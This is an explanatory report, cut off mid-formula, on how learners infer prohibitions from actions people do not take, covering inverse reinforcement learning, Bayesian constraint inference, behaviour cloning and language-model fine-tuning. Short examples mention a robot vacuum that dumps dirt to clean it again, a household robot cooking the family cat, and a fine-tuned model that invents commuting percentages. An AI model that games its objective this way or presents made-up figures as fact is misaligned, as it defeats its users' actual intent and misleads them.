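# Learning Prohibitions from Actions Not Taken

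## Background: inferring goals and rules from behaviour

People often forgo actions that would benefit them, and an observer can sometimes learn a rule from the omission. For example, a commuter who is late for a train reaches a pedestrian crossing where the light is red and the road is empty. Crossing would save a minute, but the commuter waits. A visitor unfamiliar with such lights who saw this happen a few dozen times might correctly conclude that a red light forbids people to cross. The visitor could also misinterpret the waiting, because one commuter may not have checked the road and another may have wanted to rest a bad knee.

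Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the inference of an agent's goals from its behaviour. Computer scientists use it to study when the absence of a valuable action shows that a rule forbids that action. The demonstrator is the agent being observed, and the learner is the system that observes it and draws conclusions. An untaken action is one that the demonstrator could have performed but did not, such as crossing on red.

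### Markov decision processes

Most of this work describes behaviour with a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices. An MDP has a set of states, the actions available in each state, the transitions (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action) and a reward, a number that measures how much a state or action is worth to the agent. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier. Many versions add a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight.

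The crossing is a small MDP with three states: at the kerb on red, at the kerb on green, and across the road. The commuter can wait or cross on red, but can only cross on green, which keeps the example small. If the commuter waits, the light always turns green after a minute, and crossing always succeeds. Waiting has a reward of −1, reaching the far side has a reward of 5, and there is no discount.

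A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from start to finish. This MDP has only two trajectories: crossing at once, which earns 5, and waiting before crossing, which earns 4. A demonstration is a trajectory that the learner observes. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches for the policy that collects the most reward, which here means crossing on red. The commuter waited, so either the commuter chose badly or the model leaves something out.

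### Inverse reinforcement learning

Control engineers posed the inverse problem first. In optimal control, an engineer knows which quantity a system should minimise, such as fuel use, and works out how to steer the system. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from the optimal policy, asked which criteria would lead to it, and solved some simple cases. Rudolf Kalman gave a much fuller treatment in 1964 for linear systems with quadratic costs. His main result, according to *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020), was a necessary and sufficient condition for a linear policy to be optimal in such a problem.

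The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the question for learning machines in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell worked it out for MDPs in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Suppose that the demonstrator takes action 1 in every state, which one can always arrange by relabelling the actions. Ng and Russell proved that this policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action *a*,

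(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P₁ and Pₐ are the transition probability matrices for actions 1 and *a*, γ is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state under the demonstrator's policy. Multiplying it by P₁ − Pₐ gives the difference in expected value between the states that action 1 leads to and those that action *a* leads to. The inequality therefore requires that switching to *a* for a single step never helps.

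Far too many rewards pass this test. Any constant reward passes, including zero everywhere, because it makes all policies equally good. Doubling a reward that passes, or adding two of them together, gives another that passes. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and dealt with it by adding preferences of their own. As Jordan Alexander explains in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), they looked for the reward that puts the largest gap between the demonstrator's action and the next best one, and favoured small rewards confined to a few states. These are sensible ways to pick one candidate, but they don't guarantee that it is the demonstrator's actual reward.

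Several rewards could also explain why the commuter waits at the crossing. The commuter may enjoy standing in the sun, so that waiting is worth +2 instead of −1. The commuter may fear a fine, so that crossing on red carries a penalty of 3. Or the reward may be zero throughout, which makes waiting as good as any other action. Waiting is optimal in all three cases, so more footage of the same commuter on the same sunny morning will not show which one is correct. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out, Russell noticed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

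A change of setting can help, because in the rain the sun-lover crosses while the commuter who fears a fine still waits. More generally, Cao and colleagues proved that when demonstrators' choices are partly random, an observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

IRL can also be useful when some ambiguity remains. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe to be the largest published application of IRL, in which a team working with Google Maps data inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of global route quality by 16–24%. A route planner needs a reward that predicts which roads people prefer, but it doesn't need to know why they avoid the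 others. Such a reward is not enough to tell whether people avoid a road because it is closed to traffic or because it is ugly.

### Noisily rational behaviour

IRL also needs an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists this as a difficulty separate from degeneracy, since the true relation between what people prefer and what they do is very complex. Early work assumed that demonstrators act optimally. Under that assumption, if a commuter crossed on red once by mistake, that would count as proof that crossing on red was the best thing to do.

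A more forgiving assumption is that demonstrators are noisily rational: they choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. The usual version comes from the maximum entropy method that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it for an MDP whose transitions involve no chance. The probability of a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

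P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all feasible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to one. Infeasible trajectories have probability zero.

The parameter β ≥ 0 measures how closely behaviour follows reward. At β = 0, every feasible trajectory is equally likely. As β grows, probability concentrates on the best trajectory, and in the limit the demonstrator always chooses it. Each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e^β times as likely relative to the others. At the crossing, where the two trajectories differ by one unit, a commuter with no rule to obey crosses at once 73% of the time if β = 1 and 99.3% of the time if β = 5. A high β therefore makes an untaken action more surprising. If the learner believes that commuters choose almost at random, it learns almost nothing from seeing one wait on red.

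Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish a careful chooser from a careless one with more at stake. Scobee and Sastry absorb β into the reward.

Economists working on dynamic discrete choice independently reached nearly the same formula, but they interpret the randomness differently. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists assume that people choose the best action given everything they know, and that the choice looks random only because the observer sees less. The commuter on the empty road, for example, may have seen a police officer in a doorway. This interpretation matters for untaken actions because an action that looks valuable to the learner may have looked quite different to the person who declined it.

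### Prohibitions, costs and impossibilities

A prohibition, or hard constraint, rules out an action or state regardless of its reward. Scobee and Sastry represent it as a set of state–action pairs and impose it by deleting those pairs from the MDP. If a deletion leaves a state with no permitted action, they also delete any action that is certain to lead there. At the crossing, the prohibition is a single pair, crossing while the light is red, and deleting that pair leaves waiting as the only trajectory.

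A cost leaves the action available but lowers its reward, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it. A commuter who treats the fine for crossing on red as a cost will pay it on the morning of a job interview. The table gives the commuter's probability of crossing on red under the exp(βR) model.

| What stands against crossing on red | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 73% | 99.3% |
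| A cost of 3 | 50% | 12% | 0.005% |
| A cost of 11 | 50% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| A prohibition | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A cost never reduces the probability of a violation to zero, but it may make violations so rare that no record of realistic length would include one. It is then hard to know whether a large cost can be distinguished from a prohibition from data in practice. The table also shows the trade-off between β and reward, since a cost of 3 with β = 5 predicts the same behaviour as a cost of 11 with β = 1.

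An action may also be absent from the data because it is physically impossible. Scobee and Sastry describe a generic car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For a particular car on a particular road, a speed limit may prohibit anything above 100 km/h, and the engine may be incapable of more than 4 m/s². That car's trajectories will never exceed either limit, and Scobee and Sastry count both as constraints. The difference between prohibited and impossible actions doesn't affect predictions about this car, but it matters when the learned constraints are applied to another, because a car with a stronger engine may accelerate harder but still has to keep to the speed limit. A robot that learns from people constantly faces this problem, since its body can do things that theirs cannot.

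A soft constraint falls between a prohibition and a penalty. It limits how much or how often something may happen on average. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines hard and soft constraints with the same inequality, which requires the expected total of some harmful quantity not to exceed a threshold. The constraint is hard when the threshold is at its minimum, usually zero. With a higher threshold it is soft, and some trajectories may exceed the threshold as long as others stay far enough below it. The survey also shows that an agent can meet such a limit by maximising reward minus a suitable multiple of the harmful quantity, so a soft constraint behaves much like a penalty set to keep the average down.

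A norm is a rule of conduct that a group shares, whether or not anyone has written it down. Norms can be strong or weak. Under the same traffic law, nearly everyone in one town may treat a red light as a prohibition, while people in the next town treat it as only a slight reason to stop.

### Why obeyed rules leave so little trace

People who obey a rule produce no examples of breaking it. Liu and colleagues describe the usual situation, in which the learner cannot observe the costs and has only demonstrations that already satisfy the hidden constraints. For example, a thousand recordings of law-abiding commuters show nobody crossing on red and contain no labels marking any action as forbidden.

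The recordings also show nobody hopping across on one leg or stopping halfway to read a newspaper. No rule is needed to explain those absences, because neither action would have gained the commuters anything. Crossing on red would have saved them a minute, but a list of what never happened doesn't distinguish it from the other two. The learner needs some estimate of the reward to tell the difference.

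Inverse constraint learning infers the constraints that explain observed behaviour. It usually takes the reward as known, often something simple such as reaching the destination quickly. If reward and constraints are both unknown, as Liu and colleagues note, many combinations of the two explain the same demonstrations. Fixing the reward rules out some of these combinations, but several different sets of constraints may still fit. The inferred constraints also depend heavily on the assumed reward. A learner that wrongly assumes every commuter is in a hurry will infer prohibitions whenever someone takes longer than necessary.

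Inferring rules from behaviour is useful because some rules are hard to write down. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging on a highway, where the proper distance between cars depends on their speed, the density of traffic and the weather. Experienced drivers keep that distance but cannot state a formula for it.

### Learning human values

Specifying goals explicitly is harder still when they must cover everything people care about. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. They doubted that anyone could specify human preferences explicitly across broad domains. They argued that even a literal encoding of the law would be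 unsatisfactory, because legislators expect the people who apply laws to be flexible and to share the background values already. They suggested IRL as one approach that might work, with the system inferring preferences by observing people who act more or less rationally.

In Conn (2016), *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, Russell argues that since nobody seems to know how to program the right objective, the robot should learn what people care about by watching and interacting with them. Conn gives the example of a household robot that is told to cook a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house, and cooks the family cat. Families never demonstrate their refusal to cook the cat, so a learner has to infer it from all the meatless dinners in homes that had one. It can do this only if its model includes the cat as a possible source of protein.

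*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in the simplest version of the proposal. The first is that a robot that adopts the reward it infers from a person's morning routine will try to get coffee for itself. This is easily corrected by giving the robot the fixed aim of serving the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second is that IRL assumes the demonstrator performs the task efficiently, without regard to the observer, and an efficient performance can teach the observer little. In the paper's navigation example, a robot that watched an expert go straight to the best location learned little beyond where that location was. It learned more about the whole map from a less direct route that passed through both areas of high reward.

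Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat inferring a person's goals as a game in which the person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to ask questions. Most methods for inferring prohibitions still use the older setup, in which the learner only watches people and infers what it can from the actions they don't take.

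## The basic inference: a traveller who avoids the shorter bridge

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the inference with a cartoon in which an agent must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal, and earns more the sooner it arrives. The lower bridge is on the shorter route, so an agent trained in a simulator takes it. In the real world, a lion that is missing from the simulator occupies that bridge. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge, which earns less under the simulator's reward. A learner that watches the expert can conclude that there is some reason to avoid the lower bridge, even though it has never seen the lion. The cartoon introduces an algorithm that learns constraints with a neural network, but this inference requires only comparing the rewards of the two routes.

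People seem to reason in a similar way from infancy, expecting a detour to have a reason. *Sharing the World* describes an experiment by Csibra and colleagues in which nine-month-olds repeatedly saw a small ball jump over an obstacle to reach a large ball. Once the obstacle was gone, the infants expected the small ball to go straight to the large one and were surprised if it kept jumping.

Scobee and Sastry describe an earlier method that uses the same reasoning: if the demonstrator could have got more reward by going through some place but didn't, an unknown constraint must have prevented it. This conclusion is justified only if the demonstrator never makes mistakes. A noisily rational traveller sometimes takes the longer route for no good reason, so each time the traveller avoids the shorter one, a prohibition only becomes more probable. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities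 given new evidence, gives the size of the change.

### Bayes' rule with two routes

It is easiest to start with a world in which a prohibition is the only thing that could keep the traveller off the shorter bridge. Let Δ be the bridge's advantage, meaning the reward of the trip across it minus the reward of the longer trip. If there is no prohibition, a traveller with rationality parameter β takes the shorter bridge with probability

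q = e^(βΔ) / (1 + e^(βΔ))

This is the exp(βR) formula for two trajectories, after dividing top and bottom by the weight of the longer one. If the bridge is prohibited and the traveller obeys, the probability of taking it is zero.

The learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives to a prohibition before watching anyone. Suppose that this is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. For each observation, the learner multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio: the probability of the observation if there is a prohibition, divided by its probability if there is none. An avoidance has probability 1 in the first case and 1 − q in the second, so it multiplies the odds by

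1 / (1 − q) = 1 + e^(βΔ)

After *n* avoidances, the odds are (1 + e^(βΔ))ⁿ to 19. Converting these odds back into a probability gives the posterior, the learner's revised belief.

| Advantage of the shorter bridge | Chance of taking it if there is no prohibition | Posterior after 1 avoidance | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| βΔ = 2 (clearly better) | 88% | 31% | 79% | 97% |
| βΔ = 0 (no better or worse) | 50% | 10% | 17% | 30% |
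| βΔ = −2 (clearly worse) | 12% | 6% | 6% | 7% |

The traveller avoids the bridge three times in every row, but this is stronger evidence of a prohibition when the bridge is more worth using. In the top row, a traveller free to use the bridge would avoid it on all three trips only about once in 590 sets of three, so the learner becomes almost certain of a prohibition. In the bottom row, a free traveller would avoid the bridge most of the time, so the three trips hardly change the learner's belief.

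The bottom row also shows a weakness in the noise model. The posterior keeps rising and passes 95% after 47 avoidances. The formula implies that people who dislike a bridge still take it about once in eight trips, so a long run without a crossing counts as evidence of a prohibition. But a real traveller who is afraid of heights may never use a high bridge. With enough footage, a learner that applied the formula as written would infer prohibitions against many things that people just don't want to do.

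The starting probability matters too. Scobee and Sastry assume a uniform prior, which treats every set of constraints as equally probable, so the most probable constraints are the ones that make the demonstrations most likely. The factor 1 + e^(βΔ) is always greater than 1, so under this prior a single avoidance makes a prohibition the better explanation, even for a bridge that the traveller dislikes. With βΔ = −2 and a prior of 50%, one avoidance raises the posterior to 53%. A learner that picks the most probable explanation therefore needs something else to limit how many prohibitions it infers, such as a prior that makes prohibitions rare or a rule for when to stop adding them.

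*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) infers a probability distribution over possible constraints instead of picking a single explanation. A robot using such a distribution could treat a bridge with a 53% chance of being forbidden differently from one with a 97% chance.

### A traveller who may not know the bridge

So far the traveller has known about both bridges. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the traveller has never heard of the shorter one, whether or not a prohibition exists. A traveller who doesn't know of the bridge avoids it every time. If there is no prohibition, the probability of *n* avoidances becomes 0.1 + 0.9(1 − q)ⁿ, and the likelihood ratio for the whole series is

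1 / (0.1 + 0.9(1 − q)ⁿ)

As *n* grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, but the 0.1 remains, so the ratio can't exceed 10. With prior odds of 1 to 19, the posterior odds can't exceed 10 to 19, which is a probability of about 34.5%. For βΔ = 2, three avoidances now give a posterior of 34.1% instead of 97%, and a thousand more would add less than half a percentage point.

Imagine 1,000 places like this one, each with one traveller. A prohibition exists in 50 of them. In 95 of the other 950, the traveller doesn't know about the bridge. In the remaining 855, the traveller knows about the bridge, is free to use it, and eventually does. After a long enough watch, the bridge remains unused only in the 50 places with a prohibition and the 95 with an uninformed traveller, so 50 out of 145 unused bridges, or 34.5%, are prohibited. Watching for longer can't separate these two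 groups, because the travellers in both behave the same way.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse the same problem in police line-ups. They use results from earlier experiments, in which witnesses failed 48% of the time to identify a perpetrator who was present, and estimate that a witness picks an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They then suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased so that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If the suspect starts with a 50% chance of being guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, that probability peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

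Confidence falls in the line-up because witnesses at a fair line-up pick out a guilty suspect only about half the time, so a long unanimous run is a sign of bias. At the bridge it levels off, because obedient and uninformed travellers both have perfect records. It can fall there too if obedience is imperfect. Suppose a traveller who knows of the prohibition still breaks it on 2% of trips. With βΔ = 2 and the same 10% chance of ignorance, the posterior peaks at about 33% after three avoidances, then falls to 18% after fifty and 10% after a hundred, because a long perfect record fits ignorance better than it fits a rule that people occasionally break.

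To raise the cap, the learner needs evidence about what the traveller knows. A traveller who walks up to the bridge, looks at it and turns back clearly knows it is there. If other evidence lowers the chance of ignorance to 1%, the cap rises to 84%. A posterior of 95% becomes possible once that chance is below about 1 in 360.

Watching more people also helps, provided that they don't all share the same gap in their knowledge. If each traveller independently has a 10% chance of not knowing about the bridge, the cap rises to 84% with two travellers and 98% with three. If they all rely on one map that might leave out the bridge, the cap stays at 34.5% however many travellers there are. Gunn and colleagues similarly assume in their model that a badly run line-up misleads every witness at once.

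### What the inference assumes

Each part of the calculation corresponds to something that the learner has taken for granted.

| Assumption | Where it enters the calculation |
|---|---|
| The traveller could have used the shorter bridge | If not, q is zero and avoidance leaves the odds unchanged |
| The traveller knew about it | Any chance of ignorance limits the likelihood ratio |
| It was worth more to this traveller than the longer route | Sets Δ |
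| There were enough separate occasions to use it | Sets *n* |
| The traveller chooses fairly well | Sets β |
| The traveller would obey a prohibition | Makes avoidance certain if a prohibition exists |
| No other cause explains the avoidance | Leaves the learner with only two hypotheses to compare |

The advantage Δ has to measure what the shorter bridge is worth to this particular traveller. The learner can't estimate Δ from the trips it is meant to explain, because a traveller who obeys a prohibition on the bridge makes the same trips as one who assigns it a very low reward. The estimate has to come from other evidence, such as the same person's choices where no prohibition could apply.

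Learners can also be wrong about where an action leads. In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, Benac, Sharma and colleagues estimate what actions lead to, using the actions an expert doesn't take. They assume that the expert acts almost optimally, so the paths the expert avoids are evidence of what would happen on them. They tested the method on synthetic problems and on the treatment of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. A learner that applied this approach to the bridge would suspect that the planks were rotten, and need not change its beliefs about rules.

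The number of occasions matters most when the learner has no good estimate of Δ. *Missing data as data* describes the "rule of three" from medical statistics, under which a 95% confidence interval for an event's rate runs from 0 to about 3/*n* if the event never occurs in *n* reports. The rule works because the chance of *n* misses in a row is (1 − rate)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when the rate is close to 3/*n*. After 30 avoidances, the traveller might still use the bridge on one trip in ten. Three avoidances on their own rule out very little. The 97% in the first table came mostly from the assumption that a free traveller would use the bridge 88% of the time.

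Multiplying the odds once per trip also assumes that the traveller makes a fresh choice each time. Scobee and Sastry make the same assumption when they treat demonstrations as independent. But many people choose a route once and then follow it out of habit. If three avoidances come from one decision, they count as one, and when βΔ = 2, the posterior is 31% instead of 97%.

The noise model treats bad choices as random slips, but people often make bad choices in systematic ways. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of Beth, who wants to eat at a vegetarian café. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, and Beth takes a longer one because she knows she would give in to the smell of doughnuts if she got close. The paper models this with hyperbolic discounting, under which rewards gain disproportionate weight as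 they come near. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. A learner that models only rules and random slips would conclude from Beth's repeated detours that the street is closed.

In one experiment by Evans and colleagues, 31 participants saw someone walk to a doughnut shop although another was nearer, and explained why in writing. The common explanations were that the person didn't know about the nearer shop, preferred the farther one, or had set out for the café and given in to temptation on the way. Few answers fell outside these categories, so hardly anyone can have suggested that the person was forbidden to enter the nearer shop. This seems sensible, since rules against entering doughnut shops are rare and people often don't know which shops are nearby.

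Some newer work does not model random error. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start from a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, and keep every reward function consistent with that limit. Adding demonstrators can only shrink this set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can come close to the one a perfect demonstrator would have given, even if none of the actual demonstrators is nearly optimal, as long as their behaviour covers enough of the possibilities.

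Their method infers rewards, but a similar limit would work at the bridge. If a traveller never wastes more than five minutes, carelessness can't explain avoiding a shortcut that saves ten minutes, but it could explain avoiding one that saves three. The guarantees depend on the limits being correct, so the learner has to choose a good limit instead of a good β.

A newcomer may still be finding out which bridge is better. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. It first assumes only that the learner's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well at identifying the best action by guessing that it is whatever the learner did last. But no method reliably recovers how much better that action is than the others,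 because for every method there is some learner for whom the total error keeps growing in proportion to time.

At the bridge, this observer would learn which route the traveller settles on but not the size of Δ, which the Bayesian calculation requires. Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtain a better result for people whose choices converge on the noisily rational formula. An observer who knows β can infer how the rewards compare from how often these people take each action.

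The simple calculation assumes that the traveller always obeys a prohibition, so one crossing reduces the prohibition's posterior probability to zero, even after a hundred avoidances. Scobee and Sastry's method also learns a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and they propose relaxing this requirement in future work. If the learner allows for a 2% chance of disobedience on each trip, three avoidances at βΔ = 2 still give a posterior of about 97%, and a crossing on the fourth trip lowers it to about 40%.

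Other causes limit the posterior in the same way as ignorance. No matter how many trips the learner sees, an explanation under which the traveller always avoids the bridge never becomes less probable relative to a prohibition. If a lion on the bridge is as probable beforehand as a rule against using it, the posterior for the rule can't exceed 50%. The same goes for a traveller who stays away only for fear of punishment. And if the only camera stands at the upper bridge, the learner will never see anyone use the lower one, whether or not it is prohibited.

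### How people reason from missing events

Missing events are easy to overlook. In *When something is missing*, a record of a psychology project at University College London, Hsu gives the example of a person who drinks only light beer. Each drink fits the general rule that the person drinks beer, so an observer can discover the exception only by noticing that the person never drinks ordinary beer.

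Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017), in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, tested how people make such discoveries. When an event has not occurred, people can conclude that it is possible but hasn't happened yet, or that it never happens. Bayesian inference predicts that the choice should depend on how surprising the absence is, as it does at the bridge. In two experiments, the researchers varied how expected an absence was and asked participants to judge patterns in the data. Participants dismissed some absences as coincidence and treated others as meaningful, consistent with a simple Bayesian model.

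Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, examined whether people also consider why something is missing. In their first experiment, 100 students imagined that they were scientists on an unexplored island and saw 20 small birds, all with "plaxium blood". Half were told the expedition had time to sample only small birds. The others were told it had sampled only animals that tested positive for plaxium. Both groups saw the same birds, but the absence of larger animals is informative only in the second case, where the sample could have included any animal with plaxium.

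The students then estimated how common plaxium was in six kinds of animal, from sparrows to lizards. The second group gave lower estimates. The data were about 14 times more probable if there was an effect than if there was none (a Bayes factor of about 14). Some students in each group also saw five other animals without plaxium. This sharply lowered the first group's estimates, but there was little evidence of a change in the second group, where the missing animals had already suggested the same conclusion.

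A second experiment, with 225 people online, varied the amount of evidence. A robot on a distant planet collected small rocks containing plaxium. For one group, this was because its claw could hold only small rocks, and for the other, because its camera had picked out rocks with plaxium. After two rocks, the groups did not clearly differ in how likely they thought large rocks were to contain plaxium. The Bayes factor for a difference was about 2,700 after six rocks and over 10,000 after twelve. The camera group gave more weight to the absence of large rocks as the sample grew, much as a learner should when someone repeatedly avoids an action.

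People did less well when they had to consider how often the missing event would have happened anyway. In a third experiment, Hayes and colleagues told 789 participants that large rocks were either common or rare on the planet. If large rocks are rare, their absence from nine samples is weak evidence that they lack plaxium, so the difference between the claw and camera groups should shrink. Participants did rate large rocks as more likely to contain plaxium when they were rare, but there was no clear evidence that the difference between the groups shrank. Three similar experiments found essentially the same thing. However, the paper's abstract, which also draws on a fourth main experiment, lists base rates among the factors that altered the effect.

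A rare rock is like a bridge that the traveller would seldom take even if it were open. People who notice that the traveller never takes it may be too confident that it is closed, because they don't fully account for how rarely the traveller would cross an open one.

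## Copying compared with explaining: what supervised learning does with untaken actions

The learner at the bridge used an estimate of each route's value to work out why the traveller kept avoiding the shorter one. Behaviour cloning leaves that step out. It uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation, and it needs only a record of situations and what the demonstrator did in each.

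### Copying the traveller

The simplest behaviour cloner counts. The traveller has taken the longer route three times and the shorter bridge never, so the raw frequency of the shorter bridge is zero. Three trips are too few to justify certainty, and a common remedy, add-one smoothing, is to add one to every count before dividing. The cloner then gives the shorter bridge a probability of

(0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 1/5

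This calculation does not use the advantage Δ, so the answer is 1/5 whether the bridge would save the traveller an hour or lead into a swamp.

The Bayesian learner predicts how likely the traveller is to take the bridge on the next trip by multiplying the probability that there is no prohibition by the probability that a free traveller would take the bridge. The table compares the two learners after three avoidances, again with a 5% prior. In the last column, roadworks have made the longer route less attractive, which raises βΔ by 4.

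| Shorter bridge before the roadworks | Cloner's probability of a crossing | Bayesian learner's probability | Bayesian learner's probability after the roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly better (βΔ = 2) | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| No better or worse (βΔ = 0) | 20% | 35% | 69% |
| Clearly worse (βΔ = −2) | 20% | 11% | 82% |

If the bridge was clearly worse, the traveller probably avoided it only because the other route was more convenient, and will now cross. If it was clearly better, the traveller had a stronger reason than convenience to avoid it, and the roadworks will hardly change that choice. The cloner has no basis for either forecast. If its description of the situation leaves out the roadworks, it repeats its earlier estimate of 20%. If the description includes them, the situation is new, so the cloner has no trips to count and smoothing gives each route a probability of 1/2.

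Why the traveller avoids the bridge matters much less while the situation stays the same. After 98 avoidances, the cloner estimates a 1% chance of a crossing, which is a good prediction whatever the reason. More varied data also help. A cloner trained on hundreds of bridges, some with barriers across them, could learn that people avoid barriers even when the detour is long. Without such examples, a neural network will still make a prediction for an unfamiliar bridge based on its resemblance to familiar ones, but three trips don't determine which resemblances matter.

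Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that cloning needs data with good coverage and that its errors compound. One mistake takes the learner into a situation the demonstrator never faced, where further mistakes are more likely.

### Two gradients

Most cloners are neural networks that give each action a score and convert the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the scores along a gradient, the direction that most quickly makes the recorded actions more probable. For each recorded choice, the gradient on the score of action *a* is

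1 − π(*a*) if the demonstrator took *a*, and −π(*a*) if not

where π(*a*) is the probability that the network currently gives to *a*. Supervised training therefore does push untaken actions down in the situations it has seen, and pushes hardest on those the network thought most likely. A network that starts at 50% for each route lowers the score of the shorter bridge by an amount proportional to 0.5. It does the same whether the bridge is valuable or worthless.

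Maximum-entropy IRL adjusts a reward instead. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes spent travelling or use of a particular bridge. The learner guesses the weights, computes how a noisily rational agent with that reward would behave, and then changes the weights in proportion to

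(average features in the demonstrations) − (average features expected under the model)

Each average is taken over a feature's discounted total along a trajectory. If the demonstrators' average for a feature is lower than the model predicts, that feature's weight falls. Learning stops when the demonstrators' and the model's averages match.

Gleave and Toyer prove that, for rewards of this kind, following the gradient is the same as making the demonstrations as probable as possible. Cloning also does that, so the two methods are more similar than they seem. For a single choice with one feature per action, their gradients are identical.

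Behavioural cloning and IRL differ once behaviour takes several steps or the learner knows part of the reward. Cloning compares the recorded action with its alternatives one step at a time, and only in situations that occur in the recordings. IRL subtracts an average over all trajectories that are likely under the model, including those through places the demonstrator never visited. Untaken options enter the calculation through this average, which gives more weight to those with higher reward.

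In the bridge example, suppose the learner already knows the value of travel time and has one weight left to learn, on the feature "uses the shorter bridge". The demonstrations never use that bridge, so the feature's average in them is zero. Its expected average under the model is the probability that a free traveller would cross the bridge. At the start, the gradient is therefore −0.88 if the bridge is clearly better, −0.5 if it is no better or worse, and −0.12 if it is clearly worse. The demonstrations are the same in all three cases, so the gradients differ only because the expected average being subtracted differs.

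Without a restraint, the weight keeps falling in every case, because no finite penalty makes a crossing impossible. Learners usually add a preference for small weights. If the learner subtracts half the squared weight from the log-probability of the data, three avoidances produce a penalty of about 1.7 on the clearly better bridge, 0.9 on the neutral one and 0.3 on the clearly worse one, in the same units as βΔ.

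The usual ambiguity of IRL remains. If the shorter bridge is also the only wooden one, a penalty on wood fits the trips equally well but makes different predictions in the next town.

### Language models as behaviour cloners

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In this report's terms, the existing text is the situation and the next token is the action. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then often train it further on example answers to prompts, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats this stage as a standard case of behaviour cloning, since the model learns to make each recorded answer more probable.

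*Distill Where You Fail* (2026) rewrites the fine-tuning gradient as a reinforcement learning update and finds that every token from the teacher receives the same credit of 1. A token in a sentence where the writer declines to guess therefore counts no more than a token in a polite opening.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends starting with imitation because it teaches a model the form of a task. The guide's own search agent needed imitation first because, without it, reinforcement learning had nothing well formed to grade. But a model trained by imitation learns the expert's path without learning why the path was good, or what to do when no example matches.

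### The model's own answers as a contrast

An example answer leaves out almost everything its writer could have written. A learner can't compare the example with every alternative, but can compare it with the answers the model itself would have given. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, an early method of this kind.

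One example in the SPIN paper asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The answer in the training data explains that the writer has no current figures and that buses have historically been the most popular. The fine-tuned model instead wrote that 55% of commuters drive, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk, figures it had probably made up. Giving exact percentages is an untaken action here, and the model's own answer reveals it. After one round of SPIN, the model answered without percentages.

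Each round begins with the current model answering the prompts in the training set. A new copy then learns to prefer the recorded answer *y* to the model's answer *y*′ by minimising

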